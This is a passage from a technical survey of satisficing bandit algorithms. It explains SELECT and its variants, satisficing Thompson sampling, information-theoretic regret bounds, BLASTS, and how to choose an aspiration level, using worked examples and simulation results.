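3. Keep pulling the candidate as long as its lower confidence bound is at least S. This bound is its average over the n pulls since step 2 began, minus √(4 log n / n). When the bound falls below S, start the next round.

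Drawing the candidate at random works because an ordinary learner with low regret must have pulled good arms most of the time. If its regret is 20 after 400 steps, the arms it pulled were on average 0.05 below the best. With the best arm at 0.9 and S = 0.6, a bad candidate is more than 0.3 below the best, so the chance of drawing one is at most 0.05/0.3, or one in six. Longer runs make this chance smaller. The learner doesn't need to identify every bad arm, which would be impossible with infinitely many arms.

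The forced pulls in the second step protect good candidates from early rejection. After a few pulls, the confidence interval is so wide that its lower end would fall below S for almost any arm. In round 5, the candidate gets 1,024 forced pulls, and the margin is about 0.165. If S = 0.6, an arm that has averaged 0.9 passes easily. An arm that has averaged 0.7 is also acceptable, but it fails because its lower bound is about 0.535. In round 6, the margin is about 0.09, so the same arm passes.

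This strict test removes the satisficing gap from the bound. Even a candidate a millionth below S survives only if its observed average exceeds its true mean by at least the full margin, which is unlikely. Once the forced pulls are over, SELECT drops a bad candidate after about one more pull on average, however close to S it is. A test based on the average or the upper confidence bound would need on the order of 1/δ² pulls to reject an arm that falls short of S by δ.

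The strict test sometimes rejects good arms too, but this adds little regret in the long run. Once the rounds are long enough for the margin to be well below the exceeding gap, the chance that a round ends is at most one in four. Each later round adds about twice as much regret as the one before if it is reached, but is at most a quarter as likely to be reached. Its expected regret is therefore at most about half that of the previous round, so the total is finite.

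For K arms, the bound on satisficing regret is K divided by the exceeding gap, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the best arm is at 0.61 and S = 0.6, the gap contributes a factor of 1/0.01, compared with 1/0.01² in the bound for Sat-UCB. When the exceeding gap is very small, a second bound is tighter, and it grows as √(KT) up to similar factors. If no arm reaches S, ordinary regret is at most that of the learner used in the first step, up to logarithmic factors.

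### How small can the constant be?

Michel and colleagues left open whether the exceeding gap had to appear in the bound. Feng, Ma and Zhu show that it must. For any algorithm and any exceeding gap below 1/20, there is a problem with K arms in which satisficing regret is at least on the order of K divided by that gap, if the algorithm runs long enough. SELECT's regret matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

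With infinitely many arms, the minimum regret depends on how predictable the rewards are. If the average reward is a concave function of a single number, such as a price, it rises to one peak or plateau and then falls. The learner can therefore tell which direction to search, and the minimum regret is on the order of 1 over the exceeding gap, again apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner knows only that rewards change by at most L per unit of distance, the only acceptable arms may lie in a small patch of a d-dimensional space. For an exceeding gap g, there are about (L/g)^d patches to search. Checking each takes about 1/g² pulls, and each pull adds about g to the regret, so the total is about L^d/g^(d+1). With L = 1 and g = 0.01, the regret is on the order of 10,000 in one dimension and a million in two.

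These lower bounds concern the hardest problems with a given exceeding gap. When the satisficing gap is large and the exceeding gap is small, the algorithm of Garivier and colleagues can do better than SELECT, because its bound is K divided by the satisficing gap. A variant called SELECT-BoBW ("best of both worlds") achieves the smaller of the two bounds, up to logarithmic factors. During the forced pulls, it also computes the candidate's upper confidence bound and moves to the next round as soon as that bound falls below S, so an arm far below S does not use its full quota of pulls.

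In a 2024 workshop poster, *Understanding the Gaps in Satisficing Bandits*, Rouyer, Ortner and Auer also studied how regret depends on the exceeding gap. An ICML 2026 paper with the same title proves that learning is harder when arms are close to the threshold, even if the arms are easy to tell apart. Suppose the threshold S is 0.6 and two arms have mean rewards of 0.61 and 0.2. A learner can soon identify the better arm but needs much longer to determine whether its mean reaches 0.6. Until then, it is unclear whether the learner should settle on that arm or keep checking for the best one. The paper also gives an algorithm that is almost optimal in this situation.

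### Rare large losses

A constant expected regret can hide occasional disasters. A retailer that meets its service target in almost every simulation might still miss it for months in an unlucky one. Feng and colleagues call satisficing regret light-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls at least about as fast as exp(−x^ζ) for some ζ above zero. SELECT doesn't have this property. In one two-armed problem, the chance that its satisficing regret is at least T/14 is no less than

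$$\frac{1}{4}\exp\left(-2(\log T)^2\right).$$

This is too large to count as light-tailed when T is large, but it is only about 10^−42 for T = 1,000, so the result gives no reason to expect large losses in practice.

SELECT-LITE reduces the risk with two changes. The lengths of its rounds grow as a power of the round number rather than exponentially, so a single unlucky round can do less damage. It also uses wider confidence intervals, which make a bad candidate less likely to survive long. Feng and colleagues prove that SELECT-LITE's satisficing regret is light-tailed and still constant in expectation. Ordinary regret cannot be both, and they cite a proof by Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu that any bandit algorithm with light-tailed regret must have expected regret that grows as a power of T, much faster than log T.

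However, SELECT-LITE's bound has a larger constant. For a finite set of arms, SELECT's bound grows as 1 over the exceeding gap, while SELECT-LITE's grows as that ratio raised to a power of about 1.4 when ζ = 0.1 and 3.9 when ζ = 0.4. If no arm reaches S, SELECT-LITE's bound on ordinary regret grows as T^0.55 or T^0.7 for those two values of ζ, compared with about T^0.5 for SELECT.

Feng and colleagues ran both algorithms 10,000 times for 10,000 steps each, on four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with S = 0.7. Large losses were rarer with SELECT-LITE, and in a separate test its average satisficing regret was only slightly higher. Large losses were also rarer with ζ = 0.1 than with ζ = 0.4, although in theory a larger ζ gives a faster decay. This is because the rounds grow at different rates. With ζ = 0.1, the learner in the first step runs for 1 step in round 1, 512 in round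 2 and 19,683 in round 3, so a run seldom needs more than two rounds to find a good arm. With ζ = 0.4, it runs for only 32 steps even in round 10. The asymptotic decay rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing ζ for a run of this length.

### Simulations and avocado prices

Feng and colleagues used the same four arms to compare SELECT-BoBW with other algorithms, averaging over 5,000 runs of up to 7,000 steps. The satisficing regret of SELECT-BoBW, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ barely grew after 2,500 steps. The regret of Garivier and colleagues' algorithm was the highest and took about 6,000 steps to level off. The regret of Thompson sampling and satisficing Thompson sampling didn't level off. SELECT-BoBW had the lowest regret when it used Thompson sampling in its first step. When it used UCB, it did about as well as Sat-UCB and slightly worse than Sat-UCB+. With few arms, then, the choice of the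 underlying learner mattered at least as much as the more elaborate testing.

They also set S to 1.5 to see what happens when no arm is good enough. SELECT-BoBW with Thompson sampling had about the same ordinary regret as Thompson sampling alone, while Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ did worse. The regret of Garivier and colleagues' algorithm grew linearly because the algorithm assumes that some arm reaches the level. A level of 1.5 was fairly easy to rule out because it is nearly twice the best arm's average, and 0.85 would have been harder.

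SELECT had a clearer advantage with infinitely many arms. In one problem, the arms were the numbers from 0 to 1, and the average reward was 1 − 16(x − 0.25)². With S = 0.3, about 42% of the arms were acceptable. In another, the arms were points in a square, and only about 6% were acceptable. In both problems, SELECT's satisficing regret was stable from about 500 steps onward. Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ can't handle infinitely many arms directly, so Feng and colleagues ran them on a grid that became finer for longer runs. A fixed grid could miss every acceptable arm. The regret of Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ kept growing, as did that of the ordinary learners SELECT used in its first step.

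The most realistic test used 52 weeks of sales data for organic avocados in the New York region in 2015. Average prices ranged from $1.65 to $2.34, and weekly sales from 9,205 to 25,675 avocados. Feng and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data, giving predicted weekly sales of 32,724 − 7,678p at a price of p dollars, with a standard deviation of 4,100. They then simulated a shop that could charge anything from $0 to $4. The target was weekly revenue of $32,800, or S = 8 in their units of $4,100.

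SELECT used LinUCB, a version of UCB for rewards that depend linearly on known quantities. Over 1,000 simulations, its satisficing regret levelled off after about 3,000 steps. The satisficing regret of LinUCB alone, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ was higher and kept growing. When the target was 10, which no price could reach, SELECT had slightly less ordinary regret than LinUCB and far less than Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+.

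The study doesn't show that SELECT would help a real shop as much. On the fitted line, revenue peaks at about $34,900 a week at a price of $2.13, and any price from about $1.61 to $2.65 meets the target. Every average price in the data was already in that range. The demand model also describes weekly sales, so 3,000 rounds would take nearly 58 years. The comparison with Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ also gives SELECT an advantage, because LinUCB uses the straight-line relationship between price and demand, while the other two treat each price on the grid as a separate arm. The study is better evidence that SELECT can turn an ordinary learner suited to the problem into a satisficer.

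### Wireless beams and limited resources

Some systems have to choose a combination of actions in every round. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (Özyıldırım, Yaycı et al., 2026) studies base stations that send data to several users over narrow radio beams. In each time slot, the system assigns a beam and a data rate to every user and learns only whether each transmission succeeded. Trying a new combination may interrupt someone's connection, so it makes sense to stop searching once the service is good enough. The level applies to the network's average throughput per user, so one user could still have a poor connection when the network meets it.

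Their algorithm, SAT-CTS, combines cautious confidence estimates with Thompson sampling. If some assignment exceeds the target, its satisficing regret stays below a constant. If none does, its ordinary regret grows at most as (log T)², slightly faster than the usual log T. As with Sat-UCB+, the proof doesn't cover the variant that performed best. It covers a version that discards what it has learned each time it begins a new phase of Thompson sampling. In simulations, a version that kept this information had lower satisficing regret than ordinary combinatorial Thompson sampling at every achievable target, while the version with the proof did so at most of them. The model assumes that users don't move and that each beam's chance of success doesn't change. Constant regret may be impossible when rewards change over time.

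A limited budget creates a different difficulty, because earning high rewards now may use up resources the learner needs later. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, which Feng, Ma and Zhu published in October 2026, gives an example. One arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of a resource, while a "null" arm gives no reward and uses nothing. With a budget of T/2 units for T rounds, the best possible average reward is 1/2. A learner that alternates between the arms achieves this, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if S = 1/4, each of its T/2 pulls of the null arm falls short by 1/4, so its satisficing regret is T/8. Without a budget, satisficing regret can't exceed ordinary regret if S is realizable.

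Feng and colleagues therefore let the learner choose a policy in each round, which assigns a probability to each arm, and compare the policy's average reward with S. A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round has an average of 1/2 and no satisficing regret while the budget lasts, although it pulls the null arm about as often as the learner that alternates. They need this definition because there may be no single arm that is good enough and fits the budget. It suits a user who cares about the expected reward before each coin toss, but not one who needs a good arm in every round.

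The coin-tossing learner may also run out of resources early. Over 10,000 rounds, its average use equals its budget of 5,000 units, but actual use varies with a standard deviation of about 50. On average, it has nothing left for about the last 40 rounds, which adds about 10 to its satisficing regret. This loss grows as √T, so keeping average use within the budget isn't enough for constant regret.

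The algorithm, SELECTwK, first sets aside part of the budget as a reserve. In each round, it runs an ordinary learner for problems with budgets and averages all the policies the learner used, because drawing one at random, as SELECT does, could produce a policy that uses too many resources or earns too little. SELECTwK then adds a small probability of pulling the null arm, to lower consumption further, and pulls arms according to the resulting policy for a fixed number of steps. After those steps, it keeps the policy as long as the lower confidence bound on reward is at least S and the upper confidence bound on the use of each resource is within the reduced budget.

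Feng and colleagues prove that satisficing regret is constant if the budget grows in proportion to T, some policy meets the level S within the budget, and the best achievable average is above S. The reserve can be large, however. In the two-arm example, if the ordinary learner's regret grows as √T, the reserve is about 4,370 of the 5,000 units when T is 10,000. The remainder allows an average reward of only about 0.06, far below S. When T is a million, the reserve is about 11% of the budget, and S is achievable again.

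In simulations of a seller with limited stock and demand that depends linearly on price, SELECTwK used a form of Thompson sampling as its ordinary learner. Its satisficing regret levelled off when the target was achievable, whether or not there was enough stock to sell at the revenue-maximizing price. When the target was out of reach, its ordinary regret was about the same as that of Thompson sampling alone.

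## Learning a near-optimal action that takes less information to identify

Satisficing Thompson sampling (STS) looks for an arm whose average reward is within a designer-chosen tolerance D of the best arm's, rather than one that reaches a fixed level S. Russo and Van Roy developed it for problems with too many arms for a learner to find the best one in the time available.

In their noiseless example, the arms have fixed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the supply of arms is unlimited, Thompson sampling never pulls the same arm twice, because some untried arm is always better than any it has tried. Its average reward is 0.5 per round, although rewards close to 1 are available. STS keeps pulling the first arm it finds with a reward of at least 1 − D.

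Russo and Van Roy compare the two by discounted regret, which multiplies the loss in round t by α^t. An early version of the work, Russo, Tse and Van Roy's *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), points out that this is the same as counting every loss in full when the interaction ends at a random time. With α = 0.99, a recommendation system would have a 1% chance of losing its user after each recommendation, so it would make 100 on average. Thompson sampling loses 0.5 each time, for a total of 50. The regret of STS is at most

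$$\frac{1}{2D} + \frac{D}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

The first term is the regret from searching, which takes about 1/D tries. Each unsuccessful try yields, on average, half a unit less reward than the arm the learner eventually settles on. The second term is the regret from settling, since that arm is on average D/2 below the maximum. With D = 0.1, each term is 5 and the total is 10 (the exact regret is about 9.1).

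The bound is lowest when the tolerance D is √(1 − α), so a learner with more time should use a smaller tolerance. With α = 0.9999, the best D is 0.01. Thompson sampling then loses 5,000, while STS loses at most 100.

### Choosing an arm when rewards are noisy

If rewards are noisy, one pull doesn't show whether an arm is good enough. STS then relies on a prior, which is a probability distribution over the arms' average rewards before any pulls, and on the posterior, which is the same distribution updated on the evidence. With unlimited arms, each round goes as follows:

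1. For every arm tried so far, draw a possible average reward from its posterior.
2. Pull the earliest-tried arm whose draw is within D of the highest average an arm can have.
3. If there is no such arm, pull a new one.

Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, the prior is uniform, D is 0.1, and the learner has tried one arm, which succeeded in nine of ten pulls. The probability that this arm's average is at least 0.9 is about 0.30, so STS pulls it again with that probability and otherwise tries a new arm. After 19 successes in 20 pulls, the probability of pulling it again rises to about 0.64. Thompson sampling would try a new arm every time, no matter how well the first arm had done.

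When the number of arms is limited, the best arm's value is unknown, so the learner draws a value for every arm, tried or not, and uses the highest draw as the benchmark. With D = 0, the algorithm is ordinary Thompson sampling.

### Measuring the information a target requires

Russo and Van Roy attribute the advantage of STS to the amount of information the learner has to gather. A learning target is the action that a learner gathers information to identify. Thompson sampling targets the best action, A*, while STS targets a satisfactory action, Ã.

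Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A quantity X with probabilities p(x) has entropy

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If any of a million arms is equally likely to be the best, the entropy of the best arm is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. For the first arm within D of the best, the entropy is close to

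$$\frac{-D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)}{D},$$

which is about 4.7 bits when D = 0.1. A thousand times as many arms would add 10 bits to the first figure and almost nothing to the second, because the second depends on the share of arms that are good enough.

The target is the *first* such arm because about 100,000 of the million arms are within 0.1 of the best, and a learner would need far more information to find a particular one of them, such as the best.

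Entropy overstates the requirement if the target depends partly on chance. An arm picked at random from a million has an entropy of 20 bits, but a learner can pick arms at random without knowing anything about their rewards. Russo and Van Roy therefore use mutual information,

$$I(\tilde A;\theta) = H(\tilde A) - H(\tilde A \mid \theta),$$

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the arms. This is the amount by which uncertainty about the target would fall if someone revealed θ. It is zero for the random arm. It equals the entropy when θ fully determines the target, as it does for the first arm within D of the best.

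### From bits to regret

The main theorem turns this count into a bound on discounted regret. Let R* be the best arm's average reward and R̃ the target's. Then

$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[R^*-\tilde R]}{1-\alpha} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\, I(\tilde A;\theta)}{1-\alpha^2}}.$$

The first term is the regret that persists because the target is worse than the best arm, and the second is the regret from learning the target. A looser tolerance usually raises the first term and lowers the second.

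The second term includes the information ratio Γ, which is a discounted average of the ratios for each round. A round's ratio is the square of the reward the learner expects to lose relative to the target, divided by the information it gains about the target. In the noiseless example with D = 0.1, a new arm's reward is on average 0.45 lower than the target's. The new arm has a 10% chance of being the target, so finding out whether it is gives the learner about 0.47 bits. The ratio during the search is therefore 0.45²/0.47, or about 0.43.

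The proof starts from the definition of the ratio, which implies that the loss in any round is the square root of that round's ratio times the square root of the information gained. The information gained over all rounds can't exceed I(Ã; θ), because the learner's observations contain no information about the target beyond what θ contains. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the losses by the square root of the summed ratios, suitably discounted, times the square root of the total information.

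The theorem holds for any algorithm and any target, so an analyst can choose the target that gives the lowest bound. This choice doesn't help with Thompson sampling in the example with unlimited arms. Once the algorithm has probably tried a satisfactory arm and moved on, it learns almost nothing more about which arm was the target but keeps losing reward, so its information ratio grows without limit.

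The bound is loose because it is so general. In the noiseless example with α = 0.99, it gives about 14 at the best tolerance, compared with 10 from the direct calculation. With noisy rewards, a uniform prior and D = 0.1, Russo and Van Roy's formula limits the total shortfall from the target to about 144, which is uninformative because no learner can lose more than 100. With α = 0.999, the limit is about 530, and the most a learner can lose is 1,000.

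For large α, the noisy bound grows roughly as the square root of 1/(δ(1 − α)), where δ is the probability that a new arm is satisfactory. Russo and Van Roy construct problems in which no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Problems with a uniform prior seem to be easier. Their theory gives a regret bound on the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds, but in simulations of about 150 to 36,000 rounds, the regret of STS grew roughly as √T, the best possible rate. They left proving the √T rate as an open question.

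### The least information for a given loss

"The first arm within D of the best" is only one possible target. Russo and Van Roy find the most economical one with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, such as storing a photograph in fewer bits at some cost in quality. In their version, the distortion is lost reward, and the rate-distortion function is

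$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{\tilde A}\; I(\tilde A;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R^* - \tilde R] \le D.$$

The rate-distortion function gives the least information about the arms that a learner needs to keep its average loss at D or less. Suppose one of two arms always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Identifying the good arm takes one bit. A learner that accepts an average loss of 0.1 can pull the wrong arm a tenth of the time, so it needs only 0.53 bits.

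The saving is proportionally much smaller when good arms are rare. If one of a million arms pays 1 and the others pay nothing, accepting an average loss of 0.1 reduces the information needed only from 19.9 to 17.5 bits. Looking for the first arm within 0.1 of the best saves nothing, since only the best arm qualifies.

A learner may have to give up a lot of reward to learn a target, even one that takes few bits to identify. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes bits as a means to reward rather than an end. In communication, every bit is equally hard to send, but a bandit learner may have to give up a lot of reward for one piece of information and almost none for another. The rate-distortion function therefore gives a regret bound only when some limit on Γ holds for every target.

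Such a limit exists for linear bandits, in which each action is a list of p numbers and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. An earlier bound for Thompson sampling depended on the entropy of the best action, so it became meaningless when there were infinitely many actions. Russo and Van Roy instead use the action that would be best if the weights were slightly different, with the differences drawn at random. If the weights have a Gaussian prior, the information needed for an average loss of at most D satisfies

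$$\mathcal{R}(D) \le \frac{p}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{c}{D^2}\right),$$

where c measures the spread of the prior and the size of the action set. The number of actions doesn't appear. With p = 10, c = 1 and D = 0.1, the bound is about 33 bits, and each halving of D adds about one bit per weight.

To pursue this target, STS draws weights from the posterior, adds random noise, and picks the best action for the noisy weights. The noise never goes away, so the learner would keep choosing slightly wrong actions even if it knew the weights exactly. Running the algorithm this way is probably unnecessary. According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025), Dong and Van Roy used rate-distortion analysis to prove a near-optimal bound for plain Thompson sampling in linear bandits with finitely many actions. The 2025 paper gives bounds for infinite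 action sets where similar actions have similar rewards. In such problems, trying one action also gives the learner information about others, so aiming for the best action does not necessarily require an endless search.

### Simulations of satisficing Thompson sampling

Russo and Van Roy tested STS on 250 arms with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, using D = 0.05. They ran 5,000 simulations of 500 rounds, once with exact rewards and once with rewards of 0 or 1. In both cases, regret per round fell much faster early on with STS than with Thompson sampling. The 2017 version reports the same pattern for 250 arms with Gaussian rewards and for a linear bandit with 250 actions and 250 unknown weights. However, Russo and colleagues designed all four problems so that a near-optimal action was much easier to find than the best one.

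A more realistic simulation models a website choosing among 400 ads. Each ad's revenue is the sum of the effects of its known features, such as bright colours or a celebrity's picture, and an effect specific to that ad. The simulation has two features, no noise and only 50 rounds. STS looks for the first ad that has the best features and an ad-specific effect within 1 of the highest among ads with those features.

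STS earned an average of 1.21 per round over 2,000 trials, compared with 0.67 for Thompson sampling and 0.79 for a version of STS that ignored the features. Thompson sampling learned from the features but kept moving on from good ads. The simplified STS did settle on good ads, but it couldn't use what it learned about one ad to judge another. The learner had 50 rounds and 400 ads, so it couldn't try them all, which is the situation STS is meant for. STS doesn't have this advantage in every bandit. In Feng, Ma and Zhu's test with four arms and a fixed level, its satisficing regret kept growing, as did Thompson sampling's.

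### Letting the learner compute its own target

Choosing a good target by hand requires the designer to understand the problem's structure. The ad example needed a two-part definition that used the features first and the ad-specific effects second. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the learner compute its own target and revise it in every round. It looks for the target that minimizes

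$$I(\tilde A;\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(R^*-\tilde R)^2\right],$$

given the evidence so far. The designer sets only β, the number of bits the learner should be willing to gather to reduce the expected squared shortfall by one unit. With β = 0, information is all that counts, and the learner acts at random. As β grows, the target approaches the best action, and the algorithm approaches Thompson sampling.

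Arumugam and Van Roy call the method Blahut-Arimoto Satisficing Thompson Sampling (BLASTS), after an algorithm from 1972 for computing rate-distortion functions. In each round, BLASTS goes through these steps:

1. It draws a set of possible environments from the posterior. In a bandit problem, an environment is a complete list of the arms' average rewards.
2. It gives every action the same probability in every environment.
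3. It averages each action's probability over the environments, which gives an overall weight q(a).
4. In each environment, it makes the new probability of an action proportional to q(a) times a factor that shrinks exponentially with β times the action's squared shortfall there.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the probabilities settle, picks one of the environments at random, and draws an action from the probabilities for that environment.

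Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three arms. The arms give rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9 in one environment, and 0, 1 and 0.9 in the other. Identifying the best arm takes one bit of information. Choosing the third arm takes none, because its reward is 0.1 below the best in both environments. Its squared shortfall is 0.01, so it is the better target when 0.01β is less than one bit, which means β is below 100.

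With β = 50, the third arm's probability starts at 1/3, rises to 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59 in the first three repetitions, and then approaches 1. The first two arms lose probability because each does well in only one environment. The learner finds the safe compromise without being told that one exists. "The first arm within 0.1 of the best" would be a poor target here because it is the first arm in one environment and the second in the other, so identifying it takes a full bit of information.

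A changing target complicates the proof, because information about an earlier target may be less useful for the current one. Arumugam and Van Roy show that each observation is expected to reduce the quantity being minimized by at least the information it provides about the current target, so the total information is limited even though the target changes. For a suitable β, they prove a regret bound with the same two terms as before, except that each is doubled and the root-mean-square shortfall replaces the average. The bound holds for every possible target, so the designer doesn't need to know which one is best. The suitable β is higher for a more patient learner.

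The guarantee is weak on the problems where STS performs best. It uses the same Γ for every target, and for independent arms the standard Γ is half the number of arms. With 250 arms and α = 0.99, the bound is more than 100, but no learner can lose more than 100.

### Computed targets in experiments

Arumugam and Van Roy tested BLASTS on problems with up to 250 independent arms, whose mean rewards were uniformly distributed, using binary (0 or 1) or Gaussian rewards. With low values of β, the learner settled on a suboptimal policy, often sooner than it could have found the best one. With some intermediate values, it found the best arm with less regret than Thompson sampling, probably because the early targets were easier to learn and β was still high enough for the learner to eventually rule out the second-best arm. Satisficing early in learning can therefore help even when the goal is to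 find the best arm.

But the designer has to find such a β, and Arumugam and Van Roy tried a wide range of values. They also tested a rule that sets β in each round from an estimate of the information ratio. With 50 arms, this rule clearly improved on a fixed β when rewards were 0 or 1, but only slightly when they were Gaussian. Each result is an average over just ten random seeds.

These experiments compared BLASTS with Thompson sampling but not with STS. In the appendix to a second paper, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy compared the computed targets with a hand-set one, "the first arm within D of the best". For 50 arms, they varied β for the computed targets and the tolerance D for the hand-set one, and plotted the information each target required against its expected shortfall. The computed targets had a substantially better trade-off,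 as expected, since the algorithm minimizes one quantity for a given amount of the other. The plots describe targets at the first round, before any learning, and neither paper measures how much less regret BLASTS would have than STS with a well-chosen tolerance.

The second paper also changes how the learner chooses actions. BLASTS pulls each arm with the probability that it is the target, so it never pulls an arm known to be poor, even if the result would be very informative. The new method, BLAIDS, weighs the expected loss from an action against the expected information about the target. It did slightly better than the same method aimed at the best arm when rewards were 0 or 1, but no better when rewards were Gaussian.

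Later work applies these ideas in other settings. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) replaces the single satisfactory action with a sequence of satisfactory actions for changing environments, and *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) applies the trade-off between information and regret to recommending actions. Arumugam and Van Roy left the problem of computing whole policies for many-step tasks for future work.

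### What the method depends on

STS and BLASTS both need a prior that roughly fits the problem. A prior can help by letting the learner judge arms it has never tried, whereas many standard algorithms start by pulling every arm once. But a wrong prior can keep the learner from ever finding an arm it accepts. For example, the designer might believe that rewards range from 0 to 1 when they actually range from 0 to 0.8. With D = 0.1 and unlimited arms, STS looks for an arm with a reward of at least 0.9, never finds one, and earns 0.4 per round indefinitely. The main simulations of STS drew the arms from the same distribution that the learner used as its prior, so they don't test the effect of a wrong prior.

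The learner must also be able to sample from its posterior, which is easy for the simple bandits above but may require approximation in larger problems. BLASTS adds another approximation by replacing the posterior with a limited number of samples, 64 in the experiments. Arumugam and Van Roy give a sample size that guarantees an accurate rate-distortion function, but it grows at least in proportion to the number of possible environments. With 50 arms whose averages can each take only ten values, there are 10^50 possible environments.

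The designer must choose the tolerance, and a poor choice can greatly increase regret. In the noiseless example with α = 0.99, regret is about 9 with D = 0.1 but about 25 with either D = 0.01 or D = 0.5. With BLASTS, the designer chooses β instead and doesn't have to describe the target, but β is harder to interpret. A shop owner may know that losing 2% of revenue is acceptable, but probably doesn't know how many bits of information a squared dollar of lost revenue is worth.

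Accepting a lower reward also makes sense only if early rewards matter. With a fixed tolerance, STS can keep losing a little reward forever, and over a long enough run this outweighs any benefit of exploring less. In the noiseless example with α = 0.9999, keeping D at 0.1 leads to a total loss of about 505, compared with about 99 for D = 0.01. When there are few arms and plenty of time, the learner might as well look for the best one.

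Finally, STS accepts an action only if it comes close enough to the maximum, so discovering a better action can rule out one that was acceptable before. Suppose ordinary ads get clicks up to 5% of the time, and an ad that imitates a virus warning gets them 30% of the time. A learner with a fixed level of 4% might accept either kind, depending on which it tries first. If STS has a tolerance of two percentage points and learns both click rates, it will reject every ordinary ad and show the fake warning.

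## Choosing the level and counting its cost in reward

Setting a fixed level too low can lose far more reward than it saves by reducing exploration. With arms averaging 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and a level of S = 0.6, a learner that settles on the 0.7 arm gives up 2,000 units of reward over 10,000 steps, none of which counts as satisficing regret. A maximizer avoids this loss by continuing to explore, which sacrifices little reward with three arms. If rewards are 0 or 1, Lai and Robbins's lower bound puts that sacrifice at about 2.1 log T, or 19 units over 10,000 steps. Thompson sampling matches that rate in the long run, as Liu and Halpern (2020) note in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*.

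The learner might also have settled on the 0.9 arm and lost nothing. If it is equally likely to settle on either acceptable arm, its expected loss is 1,000 units. The most it can lose per step by settling on an acceptable arm is the exceeding gap, which is 0.3 here. Raising the level narrows this gap, which reduces the possible loss but lengthens the search for an acceptable arm.

### How high to aim when time is short

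*Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026) models this trade-off with a searcher who has a limited number of periods. The searcher draws a random option each period and receives its reward, until a reward reaches the threshold. The searcher then keeps that option for the remaining periods.

Suppose the rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new draw is then worth 0 on average, so the searcher's expected gain comes entirely from the periods after the search ends. For a threshold of T standard deviations and n periods, the expected reward per period is

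$$\frac{\phi(T)}{p}\left(1-\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}\right), \qquad p = 1-\Phi(T),$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and p is the chance that a draw meets the threshold. The first factor is the average reward of an acceptable option. The second is the expected share of periods left after the search. With 100 periods, the formula gives these results:

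| Threshold | Chance that a draw meets it | Average reward of an acceptable option | Share of periods spent searching | Expected reward per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 2% | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 1.22 | 4% | 1.17 |
| 1.6 | 5.5% | 2.02 | 18% | 1.66 |
| 2.6 | 0.5% | 2.91 | 80% | 0.58 |

The best threshold is about 1.6. Setting it one standard deviation too low reduces reward by about 0.5 per period, while setting it one too high reduces reward by about 1.1. Landgren and colleagues find this asymmetry throughout their model. They also prove that the best threshold is always finite and above the mean reward, and that it rises with the time available. With 1,000 periods, the best threshold is about 2.4.

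The best threshold is lower when each period of searching carries a penalty or when each new option resembles the last. It is higher when the reward distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes, because rewards somewhat above the mean are then more common. Searchers earn much less if they judge what is available only from peers who are doing better than they are, because many of these searchers are never satisfied.

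The asymmetry seems to favour caution when the searcher is unsure what rewards are available. However, Landgren and colleagues cite Kohn and Shavell, who showed that uncertainty can also raise the best threshold, because a searcher who keeps looking learns more about the options.

The model leaves out much of the bandit problem. The searcher usually knows the distribution of rewards, learns an option's value from one try, and can't return to an option after leaving it. A bandit learner sees noisy rewards but can go back to its best arm, so how much reward it loses by setting the level too high depends on what it does while its rewards fall short of that level.

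### The risk-sensitive satisficing rule

Risk-sensitive satisficing (RS), which researchers at Tokyo Denki University developed, uses the level in every arm's score. The learner always pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\hat\mu_i - S),$$

where ρ_i is arm i's share of all pulls so far and μ̂_i is its average reward so far. Multiplying every score by the total number of pulls doesn't change their order. For rewards of 0 or 1, this gives a simpler score, the arm's number of successes minus S times its number of pulls. Each success adds 1 − S and each failure subtracts S.

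The name comes from how the level changes the learner's response to uncertainty. Suppose arm A has succeeded in 6 of 10 pulls and arm B in 2 of 3. With S = 0.5, both averages are above the level and the simpler scores are 1 and 0.5, so the learner pulls A, which has the lower average but has been tried more. With S = 0.8, both averages are below the level and the scores are −2 and −0.4, so the learner pulls B, which has been tried less.

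The following run uses S = 0.8 and the arms with means 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. All scores start at 0, and the learner breaks ties at random.

| Step | Arm pulled | Reward | Score of the 0.9 arm | Score of the 0.7 arm | Score of the 0.5 arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
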